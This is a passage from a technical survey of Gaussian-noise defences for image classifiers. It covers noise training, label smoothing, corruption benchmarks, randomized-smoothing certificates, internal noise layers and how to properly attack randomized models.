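plus terms of order p². The new first-order term measures how the loss changes as the whole image fades towards grey. Wiemann and colleagues describe it as a penalty on the size of the gradient, because the gradient's length limits how large the term can get. That is only an upper bound, though. A network can also make the term small, or even negative, by having a steep gradient that points in a harmless direction. They also used values of p as high as 0.65, where terms of order p² are not negligible, so the formula is at best a rough guide to their experiments.

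### Why low average curvature is weak protection

An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can raise the quadratic approximation of the loss by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$$

where λ_max is the largest curvature in any direction. The gradient term, which noise averages away, is often the attacker's main tool. The curvature term is also much larger than under noise. If the noise vector is about as long as the attack, noise raises the loss by ½ε² times the average curvature over all directions. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest curvature can be 3,072 times the average if no direction curves downwards. If some directions do, the trace can be zero while the loss rises steeply in others.

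The curvature penalty can be very small for a confident network that is still easy to attack. Suppose there are two classes and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score for the correct class. Suppose also that near some image, s is 6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%, and changes by up to 30 per unit of distance. The loss curves in only one direction, and the trace of its Hessian is 0.999 × 0.001 × 30², or about 0.9. With σ = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.0045. But an attacker can reach the decision boundary by moving the image 6.9/30, or 0.23, and a move of 0.5 can raise the loss from 0.001 to 8.1.

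The Taylor expansion underestimates the noise too. Averaging the loss exactly over the noise gives 0.034, about six times the expansion's total of 0.0055, because most of the average comes from rare noise vectors that reach the steep part of the loss. Even so, 0.034 gives the trainer little reason to move the boundary. (These figures are original calculations.)

### The first reported gains, and a stronger attack

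Zantedeschi and colleagues tested Gaussian noise as a defence in 2017. They made ten noisy copies of each training image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. In one white-box test, they increased the strength of a fast-gradient-sign attack until it changed the network's prediction. The average change required was 20% of the image's norm without the defence and 44% with it.

All of the white-box tests used versions of this one-step attack. The stronger attacks were computed on a different, undefended network, and the resulting images were then transferred to the noise-trained one. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy on transferred one-step attacks from 51.6% to 60.0%. Against the three stronger transferred attacks, the noise-trained network was 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the undefended network.

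Later that year, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended networks directly in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). They couldn't obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description. Their attack uses gradient descent to find the shortest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. The table gives the average length of that change over 1,000 test images, with the wrong label chosen at random. The full defence also included a bounded activation function, which limits how large each unit's output can be.

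| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise and bounded activations | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The attack succeeded on every image, but it could keep enlarging the change until it worked, so the distance between the original and altered images is more informative than the success rate. Noise alone increased this distance by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10, so it helped, but much less than the one-step test had suggested. Zantedeschi and colleagues had hoped that attacks on their networks would become visible, but Carlini and Wagner found them no easier to see than attacks on an undefended network.

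The training noise was also much larger than the adversarial perturbations that still fooled the network. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.05 has a typical L2 norm of 2.8, about four times the 0.66 that the attacker needed.

### Noise combined with label smoothing

In 2019, *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* reported that noise becomes a strong defence when the trainer also softens the labels. In ordinary training, the target probability for the correct class is 1. Label smoothing spreads a share α of that probability equally over all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the target is 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the others.

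The table shows accuracy on MNIST under a white-box PGD attack with 40 steps and an L∞ budget of 0.3. For each attack, it gives the lower of the accuracies obtained with two loss functions.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 99.4% | 1.1% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 11.8% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Smoothing and noise, σ = 0.3 | 99.4% | 71.0% |
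| Smoothing and noise, σ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 76.8% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% |

To explain the combination, the paper uses a linear estimate of the smallest L∞ change that turns the correct class y into another class j:

$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j\|_1}$$

The z's are logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. A network is hard to attack if the gap between its logits is large or changes slowly with the input. Noise alone mainly widened the gap. Smoothing alone made the gap change more slowly but also shrank it so much that robustness fell slightly. Using both reduced the gap's sensitivity to the input far more than it reduced the gap's size.

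One explanation is that smoothing gives the network an exact target for the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. With α = 0.2, the target is ln(0.82/0.02), or about 3.7. To produce that gap on an image and all its noisy copies, the network must keep its logits nearly constant around the image. Under ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap can be huge at one point and much smaller nearby.

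The evidence from CIFAR-10 is less convincing. Under a 20-step attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, one network trained with heavy label smoothing and Gaussian noise of σ = 30/255 kept 53.9% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. That attack maximised the usual training loss. When it used the logits instead, the smoothed network's accuracy fell to 40.7%, while the adversarially trained network scored 46.9%. Another smoothed network fell from 46.8% to 19.3% when the attack's loss changed. Such large differences mean that the first attack missed many errors. None of the paper's label-smoothed CIFAR-10 networks matched adversarial training when judged by the lower score.

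The paper tested longer attacks only on networks trained with logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large logits directly. One of these networks, also trained with noise, had 49.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack and 40.9% under a 1,000-step attack. The paper states that adversarial training is more robust to such long attacks on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, logit squeezing with noise had 26.0% accuracy under a 200-step attack, compared with 16.5% for adversarial training. This comparison favours logit squeezing because the adversarially trained network was trained against only two-step attacks.

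On CIFAR-10, the paper's own stronger attacks refuted the claim that these methods can replace adversarial training. The experiments don't show how much robustness label smoothing with noise would retain under a longer attack. On MNIST, the gain over noise alone is too large to dismiss, but it was also measured with 40-step PGD.

### Errors in noise as a sign of nearby adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argue that we should expect adversarial examples from any classifier that makes errors in random noise. Their formula for flat boundaries, given earlier, puts the nearest error 0.23 away from the original input if the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1.

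The first piece of evidence is a theorem that applies to boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong (with μ below one half), the median noisy copy is furthest from an error when the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. So for any classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Training can raise this limit only by reducing the error rate in noise.

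However, the theorem applies to noisy copies, and an attacker usually starts from the clean image. In 3,072 dimensions, the copies lie at a distance of about 5.5 from that image, so a classifier could in principle be right everywhere within a distance of 3 of it and wrong on every noisy copy. For clean images, the argument therefore depends on experiments.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of the distances were close to those expected if the decision boundary were flat. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph with noise of σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" error 0.246 away, and an attack targeting that label found one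 at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error just 0.024 away.

Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error, with noise having more effect on the first and adversarial training on the second. The two quantities do not always increase together, however. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks is robust to small changes, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it scored 78.2%, while an ordinary network scored 96.9%. It had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but does little against large ones.

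If the decision boundary is roughly flat, robustness requires very low error rates in noise. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, a common L2 budget for CIFAR-10, the error rate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15 must be about 0.04%. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noise with σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

As the noise increased from σ = 0.075 to σ = 0.25, test accuracy in noise fell from 90.4% to 62.2%, while training accuracy stayed above 99%. The network was therefore large enough to fit the noisy data, and the problem was generalisation, as it often is in adversarial training with few examples.

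Individual images differ widely from these averages. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, around 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. By the flat-boundary formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31. Many of the others may be well protected, which would explain why noise training raises average robustness without making the network reliable.

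### Gains and losses on ordinary corruptions

Corruption robustness means robustness to image corruptions such as fog, blur or camera noise. It differs from adversarial robustness because nobody chooses the corruption to fool a particular network. The usual benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 or more kinds of corruption to test images at five levels of severity.

Ford and colleagues compared noise training with adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C. For noise training, they drew a new standard deviation σ between zero and a fixed maximum for each image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels. Shot noise is the random graininess of pictures taken in low light.

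| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 71.5 | 58.9 |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7 | 84.6 | 51.8 | 41.5 |
| Adversarial training | 80.9 | 82.8 | 72.7 | 77.0 |

Moderate noise raised overall average accuracy but sharply lowered accuracy under fog and reduced contrast. At the most severe level of contrast reduction, the ordinary network classified 85.7% of images correctly, compared with 19.4% for the network trained with σ up to 0.1.

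*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies carry detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Most of a natural image's strength is in its low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures the high frequencies first, and a network trained on it learns to rely on the low ones. Fog and contrast changes act mostly on these low frequencies.

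This is the earlier two-feature example on a larger scale, with high frequencies as the fragile feature and low frequencies as the sturdy one. The high frequencies in photographs are useful for classification. When Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet images, people could hardly see the patterns that remained, but a network trained on them still classified more than half of the test images correctly.

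One test of the explanation added a single wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an L2 norm of 4. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. When the added noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the other two networks. Even without noise in training, putting a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network made it worse on images corrupted by fog or contrast changes and better on those corrupted by noise or blur.

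Noise training teaches a network to ignore high frequencies, which helps explain the modest gains under attack. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks are concentrated in these frequencies. After adversarial training, the perturbations shift towards lower frequencies.

Frequency explains only part of these effects. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3% in the most severe fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest. Training on noise that matches a corruption's average spectrum evidently isn't the same as training on the corruption. AutoAugment, a varied set of image changes tuned for clean accuracy, improved robustness to nearly every corruption.

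### Better-tuned noise

Two later studies got larger benefits from noise by changing how much of it they used in training. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet50 already trained on clean ImageNet images and continued training it with noise added to half of the images in each batch. The best noise level was about σ = 0.5, which makes images very grainy when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

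Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Part of the gain is unsurprising because the benchmark includes Gaussian noise. Excluding the noise categories, average accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, with large gains on some kinds of blur and on pixelated images. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points under fog and stayed the same under reduced contrast.

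The mild losses on fog and contrast may be due as much to the test files as to the tuning. Rusak and colleagues used the public ImageNet-C images, which are compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested their ImageNet network on these files and on uncompressed images. On uncompressed images, noise training lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under reduced contrast. Averaging their results for the compressed files gives a drop of less than 0.2 points in both cases. Compression adds small artefacts that hurt the ordinary network much more than the noise-trained one, which hides the damage noise training does.

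In July 2026, Wiemann and colleagues reported on alternating clean and noisy epochs (passes through the training data). They usually ran one noisy epoch after every five clean ones, and scaled down the updates in the noisy epochs to avoid undoing earlier learning. The table shows their error rates, in per cent, for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100.

| Schedule | Clean error | Error on all corruptions | Error without noise corruptions |
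|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| Noise in every epoch | 43.4 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| One clean epoch, one noisy | 28.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Five clean epochs, one noisy | 25.0 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

Adding noise in every epoch raised the clean error by almost 18 points and made the network worse on corruptions other than noise. With one noisy epoch after every five clean ones, the network improved on all three measures, though only slightly on clean images. More frequent noisy epochs gave the best corruption robustness but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that the noisy epochs push the network out of poor solutions and the clean ones keep it from losing fine detail.

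Wiemann and colleagues also report improvements on ImageNet, including under fog and reduced contrast, but their ordinary ResNet50 did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. It misclassified 89.1% of them, compared with 60.8% for the ResNet50 of Rusak and colleagues, although the two models had similar clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 results are therefore safer evidence. Wiemann and colleagues did not test any attacks, so their results concern only robustness to corruption.

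### The same networks under attack

Rusak and colleagues did test attacks, so the two kinds of robustness can be compared directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The L2 budget was 0.12 and the L∞ budget was 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step between two pixel values in an ordinary image file. In the "learned noise" variant, a second network set the noise distribution to cause as many errors as possible, but the noise for each pixel was still drawn independently.

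| Training | ImageNet-C | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Learned noise | 51.1 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 29.1 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Gaussian noise helped on all three tests, but the attacks were very small. The training noise had an L2 norm more than 1,000 times that of the L2 attack, yet the attack still fooled the network on about a third of the images it had classified correctly. Choosing the noise to maximize its average harm raised accuracy under attack by only about one more percentage point.

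Adversarial training gave much better protection against both attacks, even though its clean accuracy was only 60.5%. It did worse than ordinary training on corrupted images, with an accuracy of 5.8% in fog, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary network, and 7.8% under reduced contrast, compared with 39.1%.

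## Noise kept on when the model makes predictions

The networks in the last section were trained with noise but classified each test image once, without noise. A model can instead classify many noisy copies of an image and return the label it gives most often. This method, called randomized smoothing, comes with a proof that no L2 attack within a certain distance of the image can change that label.

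### A vote over noisy copies

The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise has moved x:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The base classifier may give wrong answers in a small region right next to x. That region can change a prediction that depends on a single point, but the vote depends on a cloud of noisy copies of x. If an attacker moves x slightly, the cloud also moves slightly, so the share of it inside any region can't change much.

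*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into the first guarantee for networks large enough for ImageNet. Differential privacy is a way to publish results from a database without revealing any one record. It adds noise so that changing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most eᵃ times its original value, plus a small constant b. The paper treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. An attack within the budget can then lower the top label's average score, and raise the runner-up's, only within the same limits. The attack cannot change the prediction if the top label's average score is more than e²ᵃ times the runner-up's, plus (1 + eᵃ)b.

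### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a stronger guarantee. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common label, A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, B. Then g returns A after every change to x with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

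where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof finds the base classifier f for which the attack is most harmful. Suppose the attacker adds δ, which moves the centre of the cloud from x to x + δ. We know only that f labels a share p_A of the original cloud as A. The most harmful f puts those A points where the original cloud is densest relative to the moved cloud. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all the A points on the near side.

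For that region to hold a share p_A of the original cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. Moving the cloud by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves A with a share of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

By the same argument, B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A keeps its lead as long as its lowest possible share is above B's highest. Solving this inequality for ‖δ‖ gives the formula for R.

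Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attack of length 0.3 could reduce A's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. The differential-privacy argument, applied to the same numbers with the standard formula for Gaussian noise, guarantees a radius of only about 0.20. (That figure is an original calculation.)

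When p_B is 1 − p_A, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance from an input to a flat boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case here, so the formula gives a guarantee for any base classifier. But the guarantee applies only to the vote, and f itself may still misclassify a point very close to x.

Voting does not change the predictions of a two-class linear classifier f, because more than half of the noise cloud's weight always lies on the same side of the boundary as its centre. Noise at prediction time can therefore help only when the base classifier's boundary is curved or jagged.

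Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, though the true radius for a particular network may be larger. They ran a PGD-style attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial perturbations within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. If that bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

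The number of copies limits the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.75, and 100,000 certify about 1.9. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate takes much less computation, since 100 copies are usually enough. On ImageNet this took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy, and the model abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can try to force abstentions by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied.

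The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where certainty is essential. But deterministic guarantees have tended to be weaker. Prach and Lampert's network guaranteed 61.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.14, while Cohen and colleagues certified 61% for changes of up to 0.25.

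### Why the base classifier needs noisy training

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but its guarantee is useful only if f labels most noisy copies correctly. With σ = 0.5, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of about 28 from the original, more than 40 times the certified radius in the example. A network trained on clean images gets no examples this noisy during training.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of noisy training at this noise level. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the vote is correct and has a certified radius of at least the stated size. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy (apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate), unlike accuracy under an attack.

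| Data and training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean images | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet, clean images | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 56.5 | 45.4 | 34.6 |

Without noisy training, the vote on CIFAR-10 was less accurate than random guessing, which would score 10%. (Abstentions count as errors.)

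Training noise affects robustness more directly here than in a network that classifies each image once. Cohen and colleagues show that the usual training loss, averaged over noisy copies, is an upper bound on a smooth approximation of −log p, where p is the probability that f labels a noisy copy correctly. Lowering the loss therefore tends to raise both p_A and the radius, which grows with p_A.

They also found that the training noise should match the prediction noise. Any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. For k-NN, matching the noise gained almost nothing, but that result was for perturbations far smaller than the noise used in smoothing, and such small perturbations barely change the best decision rule.

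Someone who can't retrain the classifier can put a second network, a denoiser, in front of it to remove the noise from each copy. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, tested this on an ImageNet classifier trained on clean images. At a radius of 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for a classifier trained on noise. They reached 31% without access to the classifier's internals, and used the same approach to protect four commercial image-recognition services. The method still requires training on noise, but only for the denoiser.

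### What a larger σ costs

For fixed vote shares, doubling σ doubles the radius. But noisier copies are harder to classify, so the vote shares fall. The table gives the certified accuracy (%) that Cohen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 with the same σ in training and prediction.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
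| 0.5 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

No single σ is best at every radius. Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 36 percentage points, and the larger σ certified only 14% of images at a radius of 1.5. With 100,000 votes, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ, so certified accuracy is zero beyond it. A zero doesn't mean that an attack of that size would succeed on every image.

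### The weakness against L∞ attacks

An L∞ attack of size ε can change all d coordinates by ε, so its L2 length can reach ε√d. A certified L2 radius of R therefore covers L∞ attacks only up to size R/√d. For R = 0.64 on CIFAR-10, that limit is 0.012, or about 3/255, less than half the usual budget of 8/255. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so the same R covers only 0.4/255, less than the smallest step between two pixel values. To cover 8/255 on ImageNet, R would have to be about 12. With 100,000 votes and pixels that run from 0 to 1, that requires a σ of at least 3.2.

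Changing the noise distribution doesn't solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that any noise that protects every base classifier against L∞ attacks must have a standard deviation proportional to ε√d in nearly every pixel.

Cohen and colleagues point out that doubling an image's height and width lets the classifier average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. The trainer can then double σ and get twice the L2 radius with the same accuracy. But √d also doubles, so the L∞ guarantee doesn't change.

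### Denoisers since 2025

Recent work has raised certified accuracy considerably, partly by using better denoisers. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to estimate the noise in an image, so it can also serve as a denoiser. If noise η is added to an image x and the diffusion model's estimate η̂ is subtracted, the classifier receives x + (η − η̂), which is the original image plus the error in the estimate.

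*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of those leftover errors. On ImageNet, a classifier trained on clean images had a certified accuracy of 62% at a radius of 0.5. Further training on images that had been randomly noised and then denoised raised this to 68%. The paper's own method, which searches for noise that leads to especially damaging leftover errors and trains on the result, reached 74%.

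They certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each of these percentages could be off by about nine points. Their CIFAR-10 results, from 500 images, show the same order at the same radius, rising from 45.2% to 57.0% with random noise and 62.8% with worst-case noise. Random noise therefore accounted for about two thirds of the total gain on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.25, worst-case noise added nothing to the 69.6% reached with random noise.

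Lin and colleagues report much higher figures without any noisy training. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, their method has a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. It takes 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8 because it doesn't run the network on noisy copies. Instead, it approximates most of the network by a linear function around the clean image, calculates how noise would spread through that function, and draws its votes from a simple distribution fitted to the result.

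These figures are not valid certificates for the smoothed network. The confidence level accounts for randomness in the draws from the fitted distribution, but not for error in the approximation. A linear approximation is accurate only near the image, and this noise moves the image by about 28. In the same experiments, actual votes from a network trained on clean images were correct only 8.4% of the time. If most noisy copies had received the right label on 85% of the images, direct voting would have labeled those images correctly too.

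### Smoothing features instead of labels

The smoothing described so far applies only to models that return one label from a fixed list. A model that describes an image in words doesn't do this, but it often begins with an encoder, a network that turns the image into a vector of features. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averages that vector over noisy copies of the image. It measures the effect of an attack by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

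Let S be ½(1 + c), where c is the average cosine similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image. After any attack with an L2 norm of at most ε, the cosine similarity between the smoothed features and the clean ones is at least

$$2\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

provided Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. With σ = 0.5 and c = 0.8, S is 0.9, and the similarity stays above 0.5 for any attack shorter than about 0.30. If c is only 0.5, that radius shrinks to zero.

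An encoder trained without noise usually has a low c, so the guarantee again depends on training with noise. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and train two small networks, one to remove noise from the image and one to correct the features afterwards. They report that this improved the performance of several multimodal language models under white-box attacks. The guarantee covers the features and extends to the final answer only when the model chooses that answer by cosine similarity, as in matching images to captions, so it doesn't limit how much a written description can change.

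### Noise inside the network

Noise can also be added between a network's layers. Lecuyer and colleagues' method allows noise after an early layer if the trainer limits how much the layers before the noise can magnify a change to the input. The size of the noise then depends on that limit, and the guarantee still holds.

Other defences used internal noise without such a limit, and so had no guarantee. Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-Ensemble* (2018), put noise layers before a network's convolutions, kept them on in training and prediction, and averaged the outputs of several runs. Because each run draws different noise, one set of weights behaves like many slightly different networks. Rakin, He and Fan, in *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018), added noise to the weights or the activations and learned its strength in each layer during training. Noise usually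 raises the loss on clean images, so ordinary training would tend to reduce it, and they therefore combined the method with adversarial training.

### How to attack a random model

A fair test of a random model uses expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over m draws of the noise:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(\theta, x, \eta_i, y)$$

Suppose the average gradient for some pixel is 1, but single draws have a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the right sign only 58% of the time, while the average of 100 draws has the right sign 98% of the time. A long attack with fresh noise at each step gets some of this benefit without explicit averaging, but a short one can fail almost completely and make the defence look strong.

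An evaluation also has to state what counts as a successful attack. If a model mislabels an attacked image on 10% of its runs, a single test will usually miss the error, but an attacker who can submit the image 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one error. A vote over many copies mostly avoids this problem because its result rarely changes between attempts.

When Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients in this way, random defences gave little protection. One was stochastic activation pruning, which switches off randomly chosen activations at prediction time. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ attack of size 0.031 reduced the model's accuracy to zero. Accuracy was below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten. Accuracy also fell to zero with a defence that randomly resized and padded each image.

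These results mean that a randomized model's reported accuracy under attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack averaged over the noise. A smoothing certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any attack. The results don't rule out that some forms of internal noise are useful.

### Noise shaped by the network's weaknesses

Most of these methods add independent noise to each pixel or activation, and little of it falls in the directions an attacker would use. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tried to concentrate the noise in those directions. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, attacked its training images, and recorded how each attack changed the activations in the second layer. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as these changes to that layer,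 and retrained the later layers on clean images with the noise on.

The ridge calculation for linear classifiers suggests why this could work. If the noise has covariance matrix C, the penalty on the weights is wᵀCw instead of σ²‖w‖². Noise concentrated in the directions that attacks disturb therefore penalises reliance on those directions in particular.

The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. The total variance of the noise is the same in every row. Partly shaped noise has a different variance for each activation but no correlations.

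| Noise in the second layer | Attack strength 0.10 | Attack strength 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shaped | 54 | 33 |
| Partly shaped | 37 | 8 |
| Unshaped | 26 | 4 |

Without noise, accuracy was zero at a strength of 0.16. The paper's text gives 55% for fully shaped noise at two strengths, 0.10 and 0.166. The second must be a mistake, since the results show 33% at 0.16 and 25% at 0.18.

The advantage of shaped noise depended on where in the network it was added. In the first layer, at a strength of 0.10, accuracy was 50% with unshaped noise, 49% with fully shaped noise and 56% with partly shaped noise. The noise could also be shaped without using attacks. When Preble and colleagues shaped it using the network's responses to images with ordinary Gaussian noise, accuracy was slightly lower under weak attacks and higher under strong ones (33% instead of 25% at a strength of 0.18). Evidently,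 the activations that attacks disturb most are largely the same ones that random noise disturbs.

Simpler methods matched or beat the shaped noise in many cases. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the input images, in both training and prediction, generally protected better against weak and moderate attacks. Under PGD at a strength of 0.1, adversarial training reached 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for the shaped noise. Stronger internal noise improved robustness to these attacks but lowered clean accuracy.

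The true gap may be wider. Preble and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over the noise in their methods. If they skipped that step, the attacks would have been weaker against the noisy networks than against the adversarially trained one, which has no noise to average. A common sign of masked gradients is that a black-box attack does more damage than a gradient-based one. Here the black-box attack Square did less damage than AutoPGD, leaving 75% accuracy at a strength of 0.16. But Square uses the model's outputs to evaluate each change it tries, so random noise in those outputs can weaken it too.

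## Random noise used inside adversarial training

Adversarial training already moves every training input in the most harmful direction the attack can find, but adding random noise can still reduce two of the method's problems. One is instability, which means that replacing a single training example can change the learned model much more than in ordinary training. The other is catastrophic overfitting, which affects networks trained against one-step attacks. Such a network can lose all its resistance to stronger attacks within a few dozen updates while still withstanding the one-step attack.

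### Why the worst-case loss is unstable

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) study the first problem in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*. They imagine training the same model on two data sets that differ in one example, and measure the L2 distance between the two final sets of weights. If that distance is always small, no single example affects the weights much, and the model should do about as well on new data as on its training data.

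For ordinary training with a smooth, convex loss, the distance after T steps of size η on n examples is at most of order ηT/n. For adversarial training, they construct a case where the clean loss is smooth but the distance, up to a fixed maximum, is at least of order

$$\eta\sqrt{T} + \frac{\eta T}{n}$$

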